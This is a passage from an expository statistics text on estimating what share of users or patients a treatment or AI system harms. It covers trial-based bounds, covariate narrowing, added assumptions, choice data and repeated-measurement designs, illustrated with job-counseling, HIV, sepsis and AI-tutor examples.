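The correct value is always the largest of the three:

CVaR(α) = max{ −1, −h/α, 1 − (1 − t)/α }

The last term of Kallus's lemma in *What's the Harm?* is misprinted as 1 − (t − 1)/α and should be 1 + (t − 1)/α. When α is 1, the worst-affected fraction is the whole population, so the formula has to return the average effect. The corrected term gives t, while the printed one gives 2 − t. The proof in the paper's appendix also leads to the corrected term.

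If the success rate is 90% without the system and 95% with it, the share of users harmed is between 0% and 5%. The average effect on the worst-affected tenth of users is therefore between −0.5 and 0, so up to half of this tenth could go from a good outcome to a bad one. If the rates are 50% and 55%, everyone in this tenth could go from a good outcome to a bad one.

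## Narrowing the bounds with user characteristics

The bounds so far use only the overall results of each arm. Most trials also record participants' characteristics at the outset, such as age, experience or an earlier test score. An evaluator can calculate the bounds separately for each group of similar users and then average them, weighting each group by its size. The averaged bounds are never wider than those from the overall results and are sometimes far narrower. In a randomized trial this requires no new assumption, so it suits anyone who, like Kallus, would report only bounds.

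### Two groups and their average

Suppose half of a system's users are experts and half are beginners. On average, the system helps the experts and slightly harms the beginners.

| | Success without the system | Success with the system | Average effect (points) | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 80% | 95% | +15 | 0% to 5% |
| Beginners | 20% | 15% | −5 | 5% to 20% |
| Average of the two groups | 50% | 55% | +5 | 2.5% to 12.5% |
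| Totals alone | 50% | 55% | +5 | 0% to 45% |

The formula for two success rates gives the range for each group. The system can harm at most 5% of experts, because only 5% of them fail with it. It must harm at least 5% of beginners, because their success rate falls by 5 percentage points, and it can harm at most 20% of them, because only 20% would succeed without it.

The upper end falls so far because most beginners who fail with the system would also fail without it. Suppose there are 100 experts and 100 beginners. With the system, 5 experts and 85 beginners fail, or 90 of the 200. The system could harm 45% of users only if all 90 would succeed without it. But only 20 beginners would succeed without it, so at least 65 of the 85 would fail either way. The totals alone cannot rule out 45% because they do not separate beginners from experts. Separate figures for each group lower the maximum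 to 20 beginners and 5 experts, or 12.5% of the 200.

The lower bound rises because the experts' gain no longer offsets the beginners' loss. Across both groups, 10 more people succeed with the system than without it, which is consistent with no harm. Counted separately, 15 more experts succeed and 5 fewer beginners do, so the system harms at least 5 people, or 2.5%.

Dividing users into groups can only rule out possible sets of individual outcomes, because any set that fits every group's results also fits the totals. Grouping rules out the many sets that fit the totals but not every group's results.

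Some characteristics barely narrow the bounds. The lower end rises only if some groups lose on average while others gain. The upper end falls only if the two success rates add up to more than 100% in some groups and less than 100% in others. For example, separating two equal-sized groups whose success rates rise from 60% to 65% and from 40% to 45% lowers the largest possible share harmed from 45% to 37.5%, even though the average effect is the same in both groups. If the rates instead rise from 90% to 95% and from 80% to 85%, the sum exceeds 100% in both groups, and separating them leaves both ends unchanged.

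Kallus runs a simulation with seven user characteristics. When the characteristics do not predict the outcome at all, the share of users harmed can be anywhere from 0% to 50%. As they become more predictive, this range shrinks towards a single value of 25%.

### The formulas for many characteristics

Let X stand for everything the trial recorded about a user beforehand, and let p0(X) and p1(X) be the success rates without and with the system among users with those records. Kallus's bounds are

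E[max(0, p0(X) − p1(X))] ≤ share harmed ≤ E[min(p0(X), 1 − p1(X))]

where E is the average over all users.

The lower bound is the average loss among the types of user that lose on average, multiplied by their share of the population. In the example, beginners lose 5 points on average and make up half of users, which gives 2.5%. The formula includes this multiplication, although Kallus describes the bound as just the average loss in the losing group.

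No other method could give a narrower range from the same data without further assumptions. For each type of user, one possible arrangement has the least harm and another has the most, as in the example of the 100 users standing in a row. Combining the most harmful arrangement for every type produces a population that matches all the trial's results and reaches the upper bound. Combining the least harmful arrangements reaches the lower bound, and mixtures give every value in between.

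When the outcome is a score, the evaluator calculates the Makarov bounds for each type of user and then averages them. Yan and colleagues stress this order because pooling the scores first loses information. Suppose that half of the students are beginners, who all score below 60, and half are experts, who all score above 60. An AI tutor increases the share of beginners who score 40 or lower by 20 points, and the share of experts who score 80 or lower by 20 points. If these are the largest gaps in each group, the tutor harms at least 20% of students. When the scores are pooled, each gap shrinks to 10 points, so the lower bound is only 10%. The grouped calculation gives a higher bound because it can use the pass mark with the largest gap in each group, while the pooled calculation must use the same pass mark for everybody.

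Lee (2023), in *Partial Identification and Inference for Conditional Distributions of Treatment Effects*, observes that within-group bounds help when the characteristics are correlated with the outcomes. For yes-or-no outcomes, a correlation does not always narrow the bounds, as the groups with success rates of 80% and 90% show.

### Estimating the range from a real trial

With two groups, an evaluator only has to count successes. With twenty characteristics, hardly any two participants have the same record, so the evaluator needs a statistical model to predict each person's success rates. Inserting these predictions into the formulas gives what statisticians call a plug-in estimate, which can be very inaccurate.

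The formula for the lower bound adds up predicted losses and ignores predicted gains, so errors in the predictions do not cancel out. If a system has no effect on anybody, a model trained on a limited sample will still predict small gains for some people and small losses for others. The plug-in estimate includes these false losses, so the estimated lower bound on the share harmed is above zero.

*Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (Liang and Wu, 2025) measured the problem in simulated trials with 500 participants. In one set of 1,000 trials, the treatment harmed 0.1% of people. Plug-in estimates from a nearest-neighbor model, which predicts a person's outcome from those of the most similar participants, gave ranges that were too high, averaging 2.5% to 11.7%, and never contained the true value. In another set, where the true share was 19.7%, the same method gave an average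 range of 3.0% to 12.4%, which was too low.

Kallus's procedure corrects for these errors in five steps.

1. Split the participants at random into equal parts, for example five.
2. Set one part aside. Use the other four to learn how success rates depend on the characteristics, which types of user lose on average, and for which types the two success rates add up to more than 100%.
3. For each person in the part set aside, predict both success rates and correct the prediction for the arm that the person was in. The correction is the person's actual result (1 for success, 0 for failure) minus the predicted rate, divided by the probability of assignment to that arm.
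4. Work out what each person contributes to the bounds. For the lower bound, this is the corrected p0 minus the corrected p1 if the person's type loses on average, and zero otherwise. For the upper bound, it is the corrected p0 if the two rates add up to 100% or less, and 1 minus the corrected p1 if they add up to more.
5. Repeat this with each part set aside in turn, and average the contributions from everybody. The spread of the contributions gives a standard error, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of each average.

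The correction in step 3 can produce odd values for one person, such as rates above 100%, but it works on average. Suppose the model predicts a success rate of 20% without the system for people whose true rate is 30%. Half of them are in the arm without the system, and their results are on average 10 points better than predicted. The correction divides this difference by the assignment probability of one half, which gives 20 points. The other half receive no correction to this rate, so the average correction across everyone is 10 points, which brings the estimate to 30%.

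Splitting the sample matters because a group can appear to lose by chance alone. If we used the same people to find the losing groups and to measure their losses, we would count these chance losses as harm. A group that appeared to lose only by chance will show no loss, on average, when we measure it on people the model has not seen.

Yan and colleagues extended this kind of correction to scores and tested it on simulated data from 5,000 people. They widened each estimated range to allow for sampling error and checked whether it contained the true bounds. The widened range always contained them when the correction was used, but did so in as few as 7% of the runs for total harm when it wasn't.

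### What happens when the model is bad

Predictions about people are often poor, but Kallus proves that the estimates converge to valid bounds even if the model is wrong about which types of user lose on average and about which term of the upper bound applies to them. This property is called double validity. The bounds may be wider than necessary, but the true share harmed lies between them.

This holds because every mistake of this kind moves a bound outward. In the two-group example, the correct lower bound counts only the beginners and equals 2.5%. A model that predicts losses for nobody gives 0%. One that predicts losses for everybody subtracts the experts' gain from the beginners' loss and gives −5%, which is true but uninformative because a share can't be negative. No wrong choice of groups can give more than 2.5%. For the upper bound, the formula uses the smaller of two numbers for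 each type, so choosing the wrong one can only raise the total.

The guarantee requires either the assignment probabilities or the predicted success rates to be correct, but not necessarily both. A randomized trial meets this condition because the researchers set the assignment probabilities themselves. Kallus therefore considers it safe to use simple models in experiments, even when nobody believes the models describe people accurately. In an observational study, researchers have to estimate the probabilities, so they lack this protection.

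Double validity is also a large-sample property. A small trial can still give a misleading range by chance, and the confidence intervals are meant to account for that risk.

### Sampling error and the width of the range

Adding participants reduces the sampling error at each end of a range, but not the distance between the ends. The table shows both for the two-group example, assuming that each arm contains equal numbers of experts and beginners.

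| Users in the trial | Lower end, with 95% margin | Upper end, with 95% margin | Range including both margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5% ± 3.3 | 12.5% ± 2.8 | 0% to 15.3% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% ± 1.1 | 12.5% ± 0.9 | 1.4% to 13.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5% ± 0.1 | 12.5% ± 0.1 | 2.4% to 12.6% |

With 1,000 users, the evaluator cannot be confident that the system harms anyone, but 10,000 are enough to show that it harms some. Recruiting more than 10,000 helps very little.

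A report should also give the estimated range, because a reader who sees only the final column cannot tell whether a larger trial would help.

### Job counseling in France

Kallus applied the method to the French experiment with public and private counseling. *Private and Public Provision of Counseling to Job Seekers* (Behaghel, Crépon and Gurgand, 2014) reports the original results for 43,977 people who had just become unemployed and were entitled to at least a year of benefits. At the first interview, a caseworker ran a computer program that randomly assigned the person to one of three arms.

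- **Standard services:** a caseworker with about 120 clients met the job seeker once a month.
- **Public counseling:** an adviser from the public employment service, with no more than 40 clients, met the job seeker every week.
- **Private counseling:** a private firm provided the same kind of program, and part of its fee depended on whether the person found a job and kept it.

The counseling was optional, and only 32% of those assigned to the public program and 40% of those assigned to the private one took part. Kallus compares people by assignment, whether or not they took part, so the change under study is the offer of a program.

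The outcome was whether the person found work within six months. The characteristics included age, education, work experience, family situation, national origin, region, target salary, reason for unemployment and risk of long-term unemployment.

Suppose a government that offers private counseling considers replacing it with the public program. In *Treatment Effect Risk*, Kallus estimates that the change would raise the share of people who find work by 1.22 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.35 to 2.8. The change would also save money, since Behaghel and colleagues put the cost of the public program at about €657 per client, while private firms received at least €900 for each person who enrolled. Given these figures, a policymaker might well make the change.

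The overall success rates are consistent with no harm to anyone. But when Kallus used the characteristics, the lower bound on the share harmed was above zero, and so was the lower limit of its confidence interval. So some people would find work if offered private counseling but remain unemployed if offered the public program. The same was true of moving from standard services to either kind of counseling.

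The analysis does not show how this harm comes about. In the move from private to public counseling, it may arise because some people would accept help from a private firm but decline it from the public agency, and so return to the standard services.

The characteristics did not predict the outcomes very well (Kallus calls them "somewhat uninformative"), so the study is better evidence that some harm exists than of how much there is. Recording fewer characteristics can also hide evidence of harm. With the full list, Kallus found with 90% confidence that the move from private to public counseling would reduce employment, on average, across some group containing 56% of job seekers. The share harmed could be smaller than 56%, since a group can lose on average while many of its members are unaffected. With only four characteristics (age, leaving high school early, African origin and living in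 the Paris region), the analysis detected no significant risk for the same participants.

The French result is somewhat uncertain because Kallus describes the probability of assignment as constant, while Behaghel and colleagues report that it varied, reaching 85% for the private program in some areas and falling to 6% for the public program in others. Double validity requires either correct assignment probabilities or correct success rates, so the proof of harm depends on how well the reanalysis handled these local differences.

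### Why four groups are enough

Liang and Wu found that dividing users into at most four groups is enough to get the same sharp bounds, no matter how many characteristics a trial records.

The lower bound stays the same if all the types of user that lose on average are merged into one group and all those that gain into another. The upper bound stays the same if types are grouped by whether their success rates with and without the treatment add up to more or less than 100%. Combining the two splits gives four groups. The same groups result from sorting users by which result is most likely for them: success with the treatment, failure with it, success without it or failure without it.

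The evaluator uses one half of the sample to train a model that sorts people into groups, counts the successes in each group in the other half, and then swaps the halves. The model doesn't have to be correct, because it affects only the sorting. If it sorts badly, the groups are less informative, but the counts are still fair estimates for those groups.

Dividing users into finer groups never widens the true range, but it makes the range harder to estimate. Each group contains fewer people, so chance differences between the arms begin to look like losses. On average, the estimated range is narrower than the true one, so an evaluator who uses hundreds of small groups will report more certainty than the data support.

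Sorting users into well-chosen groups can narrow the range considerably. In one of Liang and Wu's simulations with 500 participants, the treatment harmed 19.7% of people. Using only the totals gave an average range of 0% to 20.6%, and sorting participants into groups narrowed it to between 16.7% and 20.4%. But the true value was so close to the upper end that the estimated range, which had no margin for sampling error, contained it in only about half of the simulated trials.

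Liang and Wu also analyzed ACTG 175, a trial of HIV drugs. They compared zidovudine plus zalcitabine with zidovudine alone, and counted an increase in CD4 cells (immune cells that HIV destroys) after about 20 weeks as a good outcome. The combination raised the share of patients with a good outcome by 11.9 percentage points. Without using patient characteristics, they estimated that it could have harmed between 0% and 43.6% of patients. Using those characteristics narrowed the range to between 0.4% and 31.8%. Adding a margin for sampling error at the 75% confidence level gave a range of 0% to 35.3%, and Liang and Wu concluded that there was no evidence of harm. The method is cautious, and in their simulations 75% intervals contained the true share about 98% of the time.

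The upper end fell by almost 12 points, a real improvement for patients considering the treatment. But 31.8% is the lowest of six figures that Liang and Wu obtained with different sorting methods and a two-way split of the sample. The other five ranged from 32.9% to 35.8%. An evaluator should choose the method before seeing the results, for the same reason as with the harm threshold. The yes-or-no outcome is also a crude measure of harm, because it doesn't distinguish a patient whose CD4 count would rise slightly on one drug and fall slightly on two from a patient who gets much worse.

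### Harm along separate pathways

Yan and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect harm, using the example of a drug that acts directly on a disease and also has toxic side effects. The drug causes direct harm if it would leave a patient worse off if toxicity stayed at the level it would have without the drug. Indirect harm occurs when the change in toxicity caused by the drug makes the patient's outcome worse.

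As with successive upgrades of a model, these shares do not add up to the total share harmed. Yan and colleagues give an example in which the population is split into two halves.

| | Without the drug | With the drug, toxicity unchanged | With the drug and its toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of patients | good | bad | good |
| Other half | bad | good | bad |

Each pathway harms half of the patients, but the drug as a whole harms none of them. Anyone trying to improve the drug would still need to know about the two pathways, because removing either one would leave half of the patients worse off than without the drug and the other half better off.

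Yan and colleagues applied the method to Moving to Opportunity, an experiment that offered low-income families housing vouchers to move to less poor neighborhoods. Earlier studies had found that moving improved adults' mental health on average. The table gives the estimated share of adults whose mental health was worse because of the offer. The direct pathway includes all effects of the offer except those that occur through the change in neighborhood poverty.

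| Pathway | Estimated range | Range including sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 32% to 46% | 27% to 54% |
| Through neighborhood poverty | 4% to 94% | 0% to 97% |
| Total | 34% to 48% | 31% to 52% |

Taken at face value, the lower bound means that the offer harmed the mental health of almost a third of adults or more. This calls for caution, partly because the outcome is a score, so even the slightest worsening counts as harm. The plug-in method, applied to the same data, also gives a wider range of 13% to 64%. Yan and colleagues' simulations favor the corrected method, but the finding is not yet firm because the lower bound changes by 20 points depending on the estimator.

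The experiment randomized the vouchers but not how poor a neighborhood each family ended up in, so to separate the pathways, Yan and colleagues must also assume that the recorded characteristics account for everything that affects both neighborhood poverty and mental health. The bounds on total harm do not depend on this assumption.

### Which users, and whose users

Even a narrow range does not identify the people harmed. Kallus suggests starting with the types of user that lose on average and describing how they differ from everyone else. This can help a developer find the fault, but not everyone in those types is harmed, and some people in other types may be. In the two-group example, at least 80% of the beginners are not harmed, and up to 5% of the experts may be.

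A developer might respond by offering the system only to experts. Compared with offering it to nobody, this would harm between 0% and 2.5% of all users instead of between 2.5% and 12.5%. But the system might have helped up to 15% of beginners, who would lose that benefit. Kallus calculates how many people could get the wrong option even under the best rule based on recorded characteristics, which here is between 0% and 10% of users. The lower end of this range is always zero, so a trial can never prove that the best rule gives anybody the wrong option.

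The range also describes the people in the trial, who may differ from the system's eventual users. If they differ only in recorded characteristics, the evaluator can reweight the groups. If 80% of actual users are beginners, instead of half, the share harmed is between 4% and 17%. If 80% are experts, it is between 1% and 8%.

Reweighting fails when trial participants differ from other users in ways that nobody recorded. People who volunteer for a trial may be more patient or more curious than other users of the same age and experience, and the share harmed among those other users could then lie outside the range. Reweighting also fails for groups that the trial left out. The French study included only people entitled to at least a year of benefits, so reweighting could not extend its results to job seekers with shorter entitlements.

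## The case for a single estimate: added assumptions and repeated measurement

Even after an evaluator has used every recorded characteristic, the range for the share harmed may be too wide to act on. Suppose a health service will adopt a chatbot only if it harms at most 10% of users, and a trial shows that it raises the success rate from 50% to 55%. The share harmed could be anywhere from 0% to 45%, so the service would adopt the chatbot if it relied on the lower bound and reject it if it relied on the upper bound. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes decision rules based on either bound, and a mixed rule that uses a weighted average of the two. Under the mixed rule, the chatbot passes if the service gives the lower bound a weight of at least 78%, but the trial results don't determine what the weight should be.

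Wu and colleagues also point out that only extreme populations reach either end of the range. Someone who knows the task may have good reason to think its users are not such a population. The best argument for a single estimate, or at least a much narrower range, is that decision-makers will rely on such knowledge anyway, and an explicit assumption is easier to criticize than an unstated guess.

### Assuming that nobody is worse off

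The simplest way to get a single number is to assume monotonicity, which here means that the system makes nobody worse off. The share helped then equals the average effect. The assumption is little use for estimating the share harmed, because it sets that share to zero, but it is more useful for studying who benefits. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, use it to check whether a program such as job training reaches the same proportion of the people it would help in each social group. They consider the assumption defensible for programs that give people something extra.

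Even these programs can harm people, as Kallus found in the French counseling experiment. Monotonicity is false if any subgroup is worse off on average, as the beginners were in the earlier example.

No trial can confirm the assumption that no one is harmed, because some people in a subgroup may be harmed even when the subgroup gains on average. Kallus and Zhou therefore relax the assumption gradually, by setting a maximum for the share harmed among each type of user and working out how far their conclusions could change. For example, if the average gain is 5 percentage points and the system harms at most 2% of people, it helps between 5% and 7%.

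### Keeping everyone in the same rank

Rank preservation is the assumption that each person would have the same outcome rank with the system as without it. For example, the student with the tenth-best mark without an AI tutor would also have the tenth-best mark with one. An evaluator can then compare the two arms' scores at each rank and count the ranks at which the score is lower with the system.

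This always gives the smallest share harmed that the trial allows when the outcome is yes or no, but it may not when the outcome is a score. Suppose again that scores are normal, the average gain is 0.3 standard deviations, and the spread rises from 1 to 1.5. A person who would score z without the system scores 0.3 + 1.5z with it, so the 27% of people with z below −0.6 lose. The lower bound from the same two distributions is 4.8%. If the spread stays at 1, everyone gains exactly 0.3 and the system harms nobody.

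Users' recorded characteristics can refute rank preservation. If everyone keeps their rank, the top tenth of scorers would be the same people with or without the system. If experienced users make up 60% of the top tenth in the arm without the system but 40% in the arm with it, and the trial is large enough to rule out chance, the system must have changed some users' ranks.

Changes of rank seem likely when an AI system helps weaker performers most. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a review of studies of AI at work, describes a field study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most, while the most experienced gained less and sometimes did worse work. Such gains narrow the gaps in performance between people, so small differences in how much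 each person benefits can change their ranking.

### Treating the two outcomes as independent

Another assumption is that, among people with the same records, the outcome with the system is independent of the outcome without it. Knowing that an expert would succeed alone would then give no clue to whether that expert would succeed with the system. Independence turns the share harmed into a product:

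share harmed in a group = p0 × (1 − p1)

Among the experts, whose success rate rises from 80% to 95%, this gives 0.80 × 0.05, or 4%. Among the beginners it gives 0.20 × 0.85, or 17%. The groups are equally large, so the system harms 10.5% of all users. The bounds for the same data run from 2.5% to 12.5%.

The estimate depends on which characteristics the trial recorded. An evaluator who had only the overall success rates of 50% and 55% could make the same independence assumption about the whole population and would get 22.5%, more than twice the 10.5% estimate. The 22.5% figure is wrong because experience affects both outcomes, and an unrecorded trait could make the 10.5% wrong in the same way. If a newly recorded trait predicts success in both arms among experts, the two outcomes could be independent among them only by coincidence.

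Wu and colleagues simulated three populations in which a hidden trait influenced both outcomes.

| Influence of the hidden trait | True share harmed | Share harmed assuming independence |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 7.75% | 16.0% |
| Middle | 9.34% | 14.5% |
| Weakest | 11.27% | 13.1% |

Assuming independence overstated the share of users harmed every time, because the trait made people who would do well in one arm likely to do well in the other.

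Wu and colleagues therefore prefer a weaker assumption, that the two outcomes are not negatively correlated among people with the same records. The share harmed calculated under independence then becomes an upper limit rather than a single estimate. For the experts and beginners, the range narrows to 2.5–10.5%. For overall success rates of 50% and 55%, it narrows from 0–45% to 0–22.5%.

They applied this to records of 5,735 intensive-care patients, 2,184 of whom had a catheter passed through the heart into the lung artery within 24 hours. The procedure appeared to raise 30-day mortality by 5.5 percentage points. The bounds implied that between 7.4% and 29.0% of patients died because of it, and ruling out negative correlation lowered the upper bound to 20.7%. Since doctors chose who received the catheter, all these figures also depend on the assumption that 72 recorded characteristics account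 for the doctors' choices.

### Choosing a correlation

An evaluator who is willing to name a correlation can get a single number. For a yes-or-no outcome, Wu and colleagues show that the share harmed falls in a straight line as the correlation ρ between the two potential outcomes rises:

share harmed = p0(1 − p1) − ρ√[p0(1 − p0)p1(1 − p1)]

In a trial of 1,690 patients with severe sepsis, the drug Xigris lowered 28-day mortality from 31% to 25%. These totals are consistent with the drug having killed anywhere from 0% to 25% of patients. The formula gives 17% if a patient's outcomes with and without the drug are uncorrelated, and 7% if the correlation is 0.5. It gives zero only at 0.86, the highest correlation that these survival rates permit. The manufacturer withdrew Xigris in 2011 because further evidence failed to show that it improved survival, but the withdrawal does not show which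 value was right.

The smaller the average gain, the closer to perfect the correlation must be for a system to harm nobody. Wu and colleagues calculate that if a treatment raises the odds of success by only 1%, any correlation below 0.995 means the treatment harms somebody.

For scores, a correlation is not enough, because many joint distributions share the same one. The usual extra assumption is that the two potential outcomes are jointly normal. If both arms have a standard deviation of 1 and the average gain is g, then

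share harmed = Φ(−g / √[2(1 − ρ)])

The table applies this to an average gain of 0.3 standard deviations.

| Assumed correlation | Share with any loss | Share losing at least 0.5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 44% | 34% |
| 0 | 42% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 21% |
| 0.9 | 25% | 4% |
| 0.99 | 2% | less than 0.1% |

Assuming joint normality lowers the maximum share of people who could lose from 88% to 44%, even before anyone chooses a correlation. A trial cannot check this assumption because it shows only the distribution of outcomes within each arm. Small differences between high correlations also change the estimate substantially. In the table, a correlation of 0.9 implies that a quarter of people lose, though mostly by small amounts, and raising it to 0.99 removes nearly all the harm.

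Wu and colleagues believe that experienced practitioners can often give a rough range for the correlation, or at least its sign. But practitioners never see both outcomes for the same person, so they must base these judgments on similar quantities, such as how closely a student's marks agree from one test to the next.

A test before the trial can rule out some values. If its scores have a correlation of r0 with the final scores in one arm and r1 in the other, the correlation between the two potential outcomes is at least

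r0r1 − √[(1 − r0²)(1 − r1²)]

The minimum is 0.28 with 0.8 in both arms and 0.62 with 0.9 in both. At 0.62, the normal formula gives an upper limit of 37% on the share of people who lose.

### Adding records of what people chose

Records of what people do when they are free to choose can narrow the range without an assumed correlation. The method comes from *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013; first published in 2000). *Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) explains it with a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die without it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save 10% and kill another 10%. If a survey then finds that every patient who was free to choose survived, the drug must have some effect, because otherwise 10% of them would have died whatever they chose. It must therefore save some people and kill others, and the patients must somehow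 have known which choice was right for them.

The main example is an invented drug for a deadly disease. Results for men and women are almost identical in a trial, but differ in a survey of people who could choose whether to take the drug.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Survived in the trial with the drug | 49% | 48.9% |
| Survived in the trial without the drug | 21% | 21% |
| Chose to take the drug | 70% | 70% |
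| Survived among those who took it | 70% | 27% |
| Survived among those who avoided it | 70% | 70% |

Based on the trial alone, the drug could kill anywhere from 0% to 21% of either sex. But when men choose for themselves, 70 out of 100 survive, and only 49 would survive if all of them took the drug, so at least 21 of the 70 survivors would have died if they had taken it. These men must have avoided the drug, because the other survivors took it and lived. The trial also shows that only 21 men in 100 would survive without the drug, so it cannot kill more than 21, and the share of men harmed is exactly 21%.

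The same reasoning can rule harm out. A person harmed by the drug would die with it and survive without it. A person helped would survive with it and die without it, so the drug could have helped only those who took it and survived and those who avoided it and died. These groups are 18.9% and 9% of women, or 27.9% in total. In the trial, the drug raised survival by an average of 27.9 percentage points, so it must help all of these women and harm none.

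| Per 1,000 people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 0 | 210 |
| Die either way | 300 | 511 |
| Helped | 490 | 279 |
| Harmed | 210 | 0 |

In general, let p be the survival rate among people who choose for themselves. Tian and Pearl derive bounds on the share helped, and Mueller and Pearl give the matching bounds on the share harmed. The lower bound is

max(0, p0 − p1, p − p1, p0 − p)

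and the upper bound is the smallest of four numbers:

- p0
- 1 − p1
- the share who took the drug and died, plus the share who avoided it and survived
- p0 − p1, plus the share who took the drug and survived, plus the share who avoided it and died

*Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) extends such bounds to more than two treatments and to outcomes with more than two levels.

The data seldom give a single number. Mueller and Pearl acknowledge that they chose their figures to produce one. If the survey had shown 60% of the men surviving instead of 70%, both among those who took the drug and among those who did not, the share harmed would be between 11% and 21%. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) gives another version of the example that also produces a range.

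For a drug that helps on average, choice records can prove harm only if people who choose for themselves do better than they would if all of them took the drug, or worse than they would if none of them did. The men in the example do better because all 490 whom the drug would save take it and all 210 whom it would kill avoid it. Real patients rarely know this much about how a drug will affect them.

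The assumption that the two outcomes are not negatively correlated also fails for the men, because none of them would survive both with and without treatment. An evaluator who made this assumption would have put the share harmed at 10.7% at most, about half the true figure.

### Whether the two groups are comparable

If a drug harms nobody, the survival rate among people who choose for themselves whether to take it must lie between the survival rates in the two arms of the trial. Tian and Pearl offer this as a test of monotonicity. The women's data pass because their rate of 39.9% is between 21% and 48.9%, but the men's data fail because their rate of 70% is above 49%.

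However, a test can fail either because the drug harms some people or because the people in the trial and the people in the survey came from different populations. Tian and Pearl note that if there is no doubt that the drug harms nobody, failure shows that the populations differed. Men who join a trial of a new drug may be sicker than men who get it from their doctor a year later. If 59% of the surveyed men would survive on the drug, instead of the 49% seen in the trial, the lower bound on the share harmed would fall from 21% to 11%. Each percentage point of mismatch shifts the bound by a point, and a larger sample does not correct this error.

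Mueller and Pearl assume that everyone in the trial follows their assignment, that the survey is unbiased, and that both groups come from the same population. They also assume that a person who chooses the drug has the same outcome as if a trial had assigned it to them. They acknowledge that clinical experts rarely rely on this last assumption, because taking part in a study creates fears and expectations that can alter a patient's response. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) adds two conditions for using such data in decisions. Among people with the same records, those who intend to take the treatment and those who do not must be equally likely to join the trial. The relationship between intentions and outcomes must also stay the same until the decision.

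An AI company could combine a trial with its usage logs in this way, but the conditions would be hard to meet. Someone who turns to a chatbot only for questions they find difficult uses it differently from a trial participant told to use it for everything. The system may also have changed between the trial and the period the logs cover.

### Testing the same person repeatedly

For some outcomes, an evaluator can observe the same person with and without the system at different times. In a crossover trial, each participant tries both conditions in a random order. An N-of-1 trial switches one person back and forth several times, and researchers often run one for each of many people. Zhang and Richardson name crossover studies as a source of the information that an ordinary trial lacks.

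Araujo, Julious and Senn (2016), in *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials*, describe an early study in which Cushny and Peebles gave patients at an asylum in Kalamazoo three sleeping drugs, each on several nights, with untreated nights in between. The repetition matters because, as *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* notes, neither treating each person once nor measuring them repeatedly on a single treatment can reveal individual effects.

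Measuring each person once with the AI and once without it is not enough to estimate the share harmed, because scores vary from day to day. Suppose an AI tutor raises every student's expected mark by exactly 5, and marks vary from one test to the next with a standard deviation of 10. If each student takes one test with the tutor and one without, 36% will score lower with it, although it harms none of them. After four pairs of tests, 24% will still have a lower average with the tutor, and after 16 pairs, 8% will.

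The same mistake is even easier to make in an ordinary trial. *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* uses a simulated trial of 30 patients to show how readers who look only at the treated group may divide patients into "responders" and "non-responders". Outcomes also vary among patients on a placebo, so differences within the treated group do not show that the drug worked better for some people than for others.

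Repeated switching makes it possible to separate noise from real differences between people, in three steps.

1. For each pair of tests, subtract the mark without the tutor from the mark with it.
2. Measure how much these differences vary within each student. Since a student's expected gain is the same each time, this variation is noise.
3. Measure how much the students' average differences vary from one student to another, and subtract the part that noise explains.

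Suppose each student takes four pairs of tests and the average gain is 5 marks. The differences between paired scores have a variance of 200 within students, so noise adds 200/4 = 50 to the variance of the students' averages. If those averages have a variance of 86, the remaining 36 comes from real differences between students, which means the true effects have a standard deviation of 6 marks. If those effects are also normally distributed, the tutor harms 20% of students.

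Counting the students whose average is lower with the tutor gives 29%, which is too high because noise pushes some students who benefit below zero. Araujo and colleagues recommend shrinkage, which estimates each person's effect as a weighted average of their own result and everyone else's. Here a student's own result gets a weight of 42%, so a student who scored 6 marks lower with the tutor on average would have an estimated effect of +0.4. This is a better prediction for that student, but counting the negative estimates would give a share harmed of only 10%, which is too low because shrinkage pulls all the estimates towards the average. To estimate the share harmed, an evaluator should use the distribution of true effects instead of counting either kind of individual estimate.

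All this concerns the tutor's average effect on a student over many occasions. A student whom the tutor helps on average may still do worse with it on a particular day, just as a model can answer worse on one run than on another.

### Carry-over and learning

Repeated measurement works only if people return to their starting point between periods. Araujo and colleagues say that the condition must generally be long-term and the treatment's effects reversible, and *First-in-human to proof-of-concept* adds that patients need a stable baseline. The danger is carry-over, where the effect of one period lasts into the next. In a nicotine gum trial that Araujo and colleagues mention, seven patients with ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, each had two two-week periods on nicotine and two on a placebo. The researchers took measurements only in the later part of each period, when less of the previous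 treatment's effect would remain.

A break may not remove carry-over that comes from learning. Suppose each student spends one week with an AI tutor and one week without it. The tutor raises every student's mark by 5 in the week they use it, and half of this gain lasts into the following week. Practice also raises every mark by 4 in the second week.

- Students who have the tutor in the second week appear to gain 9 marks, 5 from the tutor and 4 from practice.
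- Students who have it in the first week appear to lose 1.5 marks. Their first-week mark is 5 higher because of the tutor, but their second-week mark is 2.5 higher because of what they learned from it and 4 higher because of practice.

All the students are alike and all benefit, yet half of them appear to be worse off. Randomizing the order removes the effect of practice from the average, but not from each student's result. Carry-over also lowers the estimated average gain from 5 marks to 3.75. It can hide harm as well. If relying on the tutor weakens students' own skills, their marks in the weeks without it will fall, and the tutor will look more helpful than it is.

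Statistical corrections for carry-over often assume that a treatment's effect lasts equally long whatever comes next. Araujo and colleagues consider this unrealistic and prefer to make each period long enough for the previous effect to disappear. For many of the outcomes that matter most, no period is long enough. For example, someone who makes a ruinous investment on a chatbot's advice can't return to their earlier finances and try again without it.

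### How many adolescents does social media harm?

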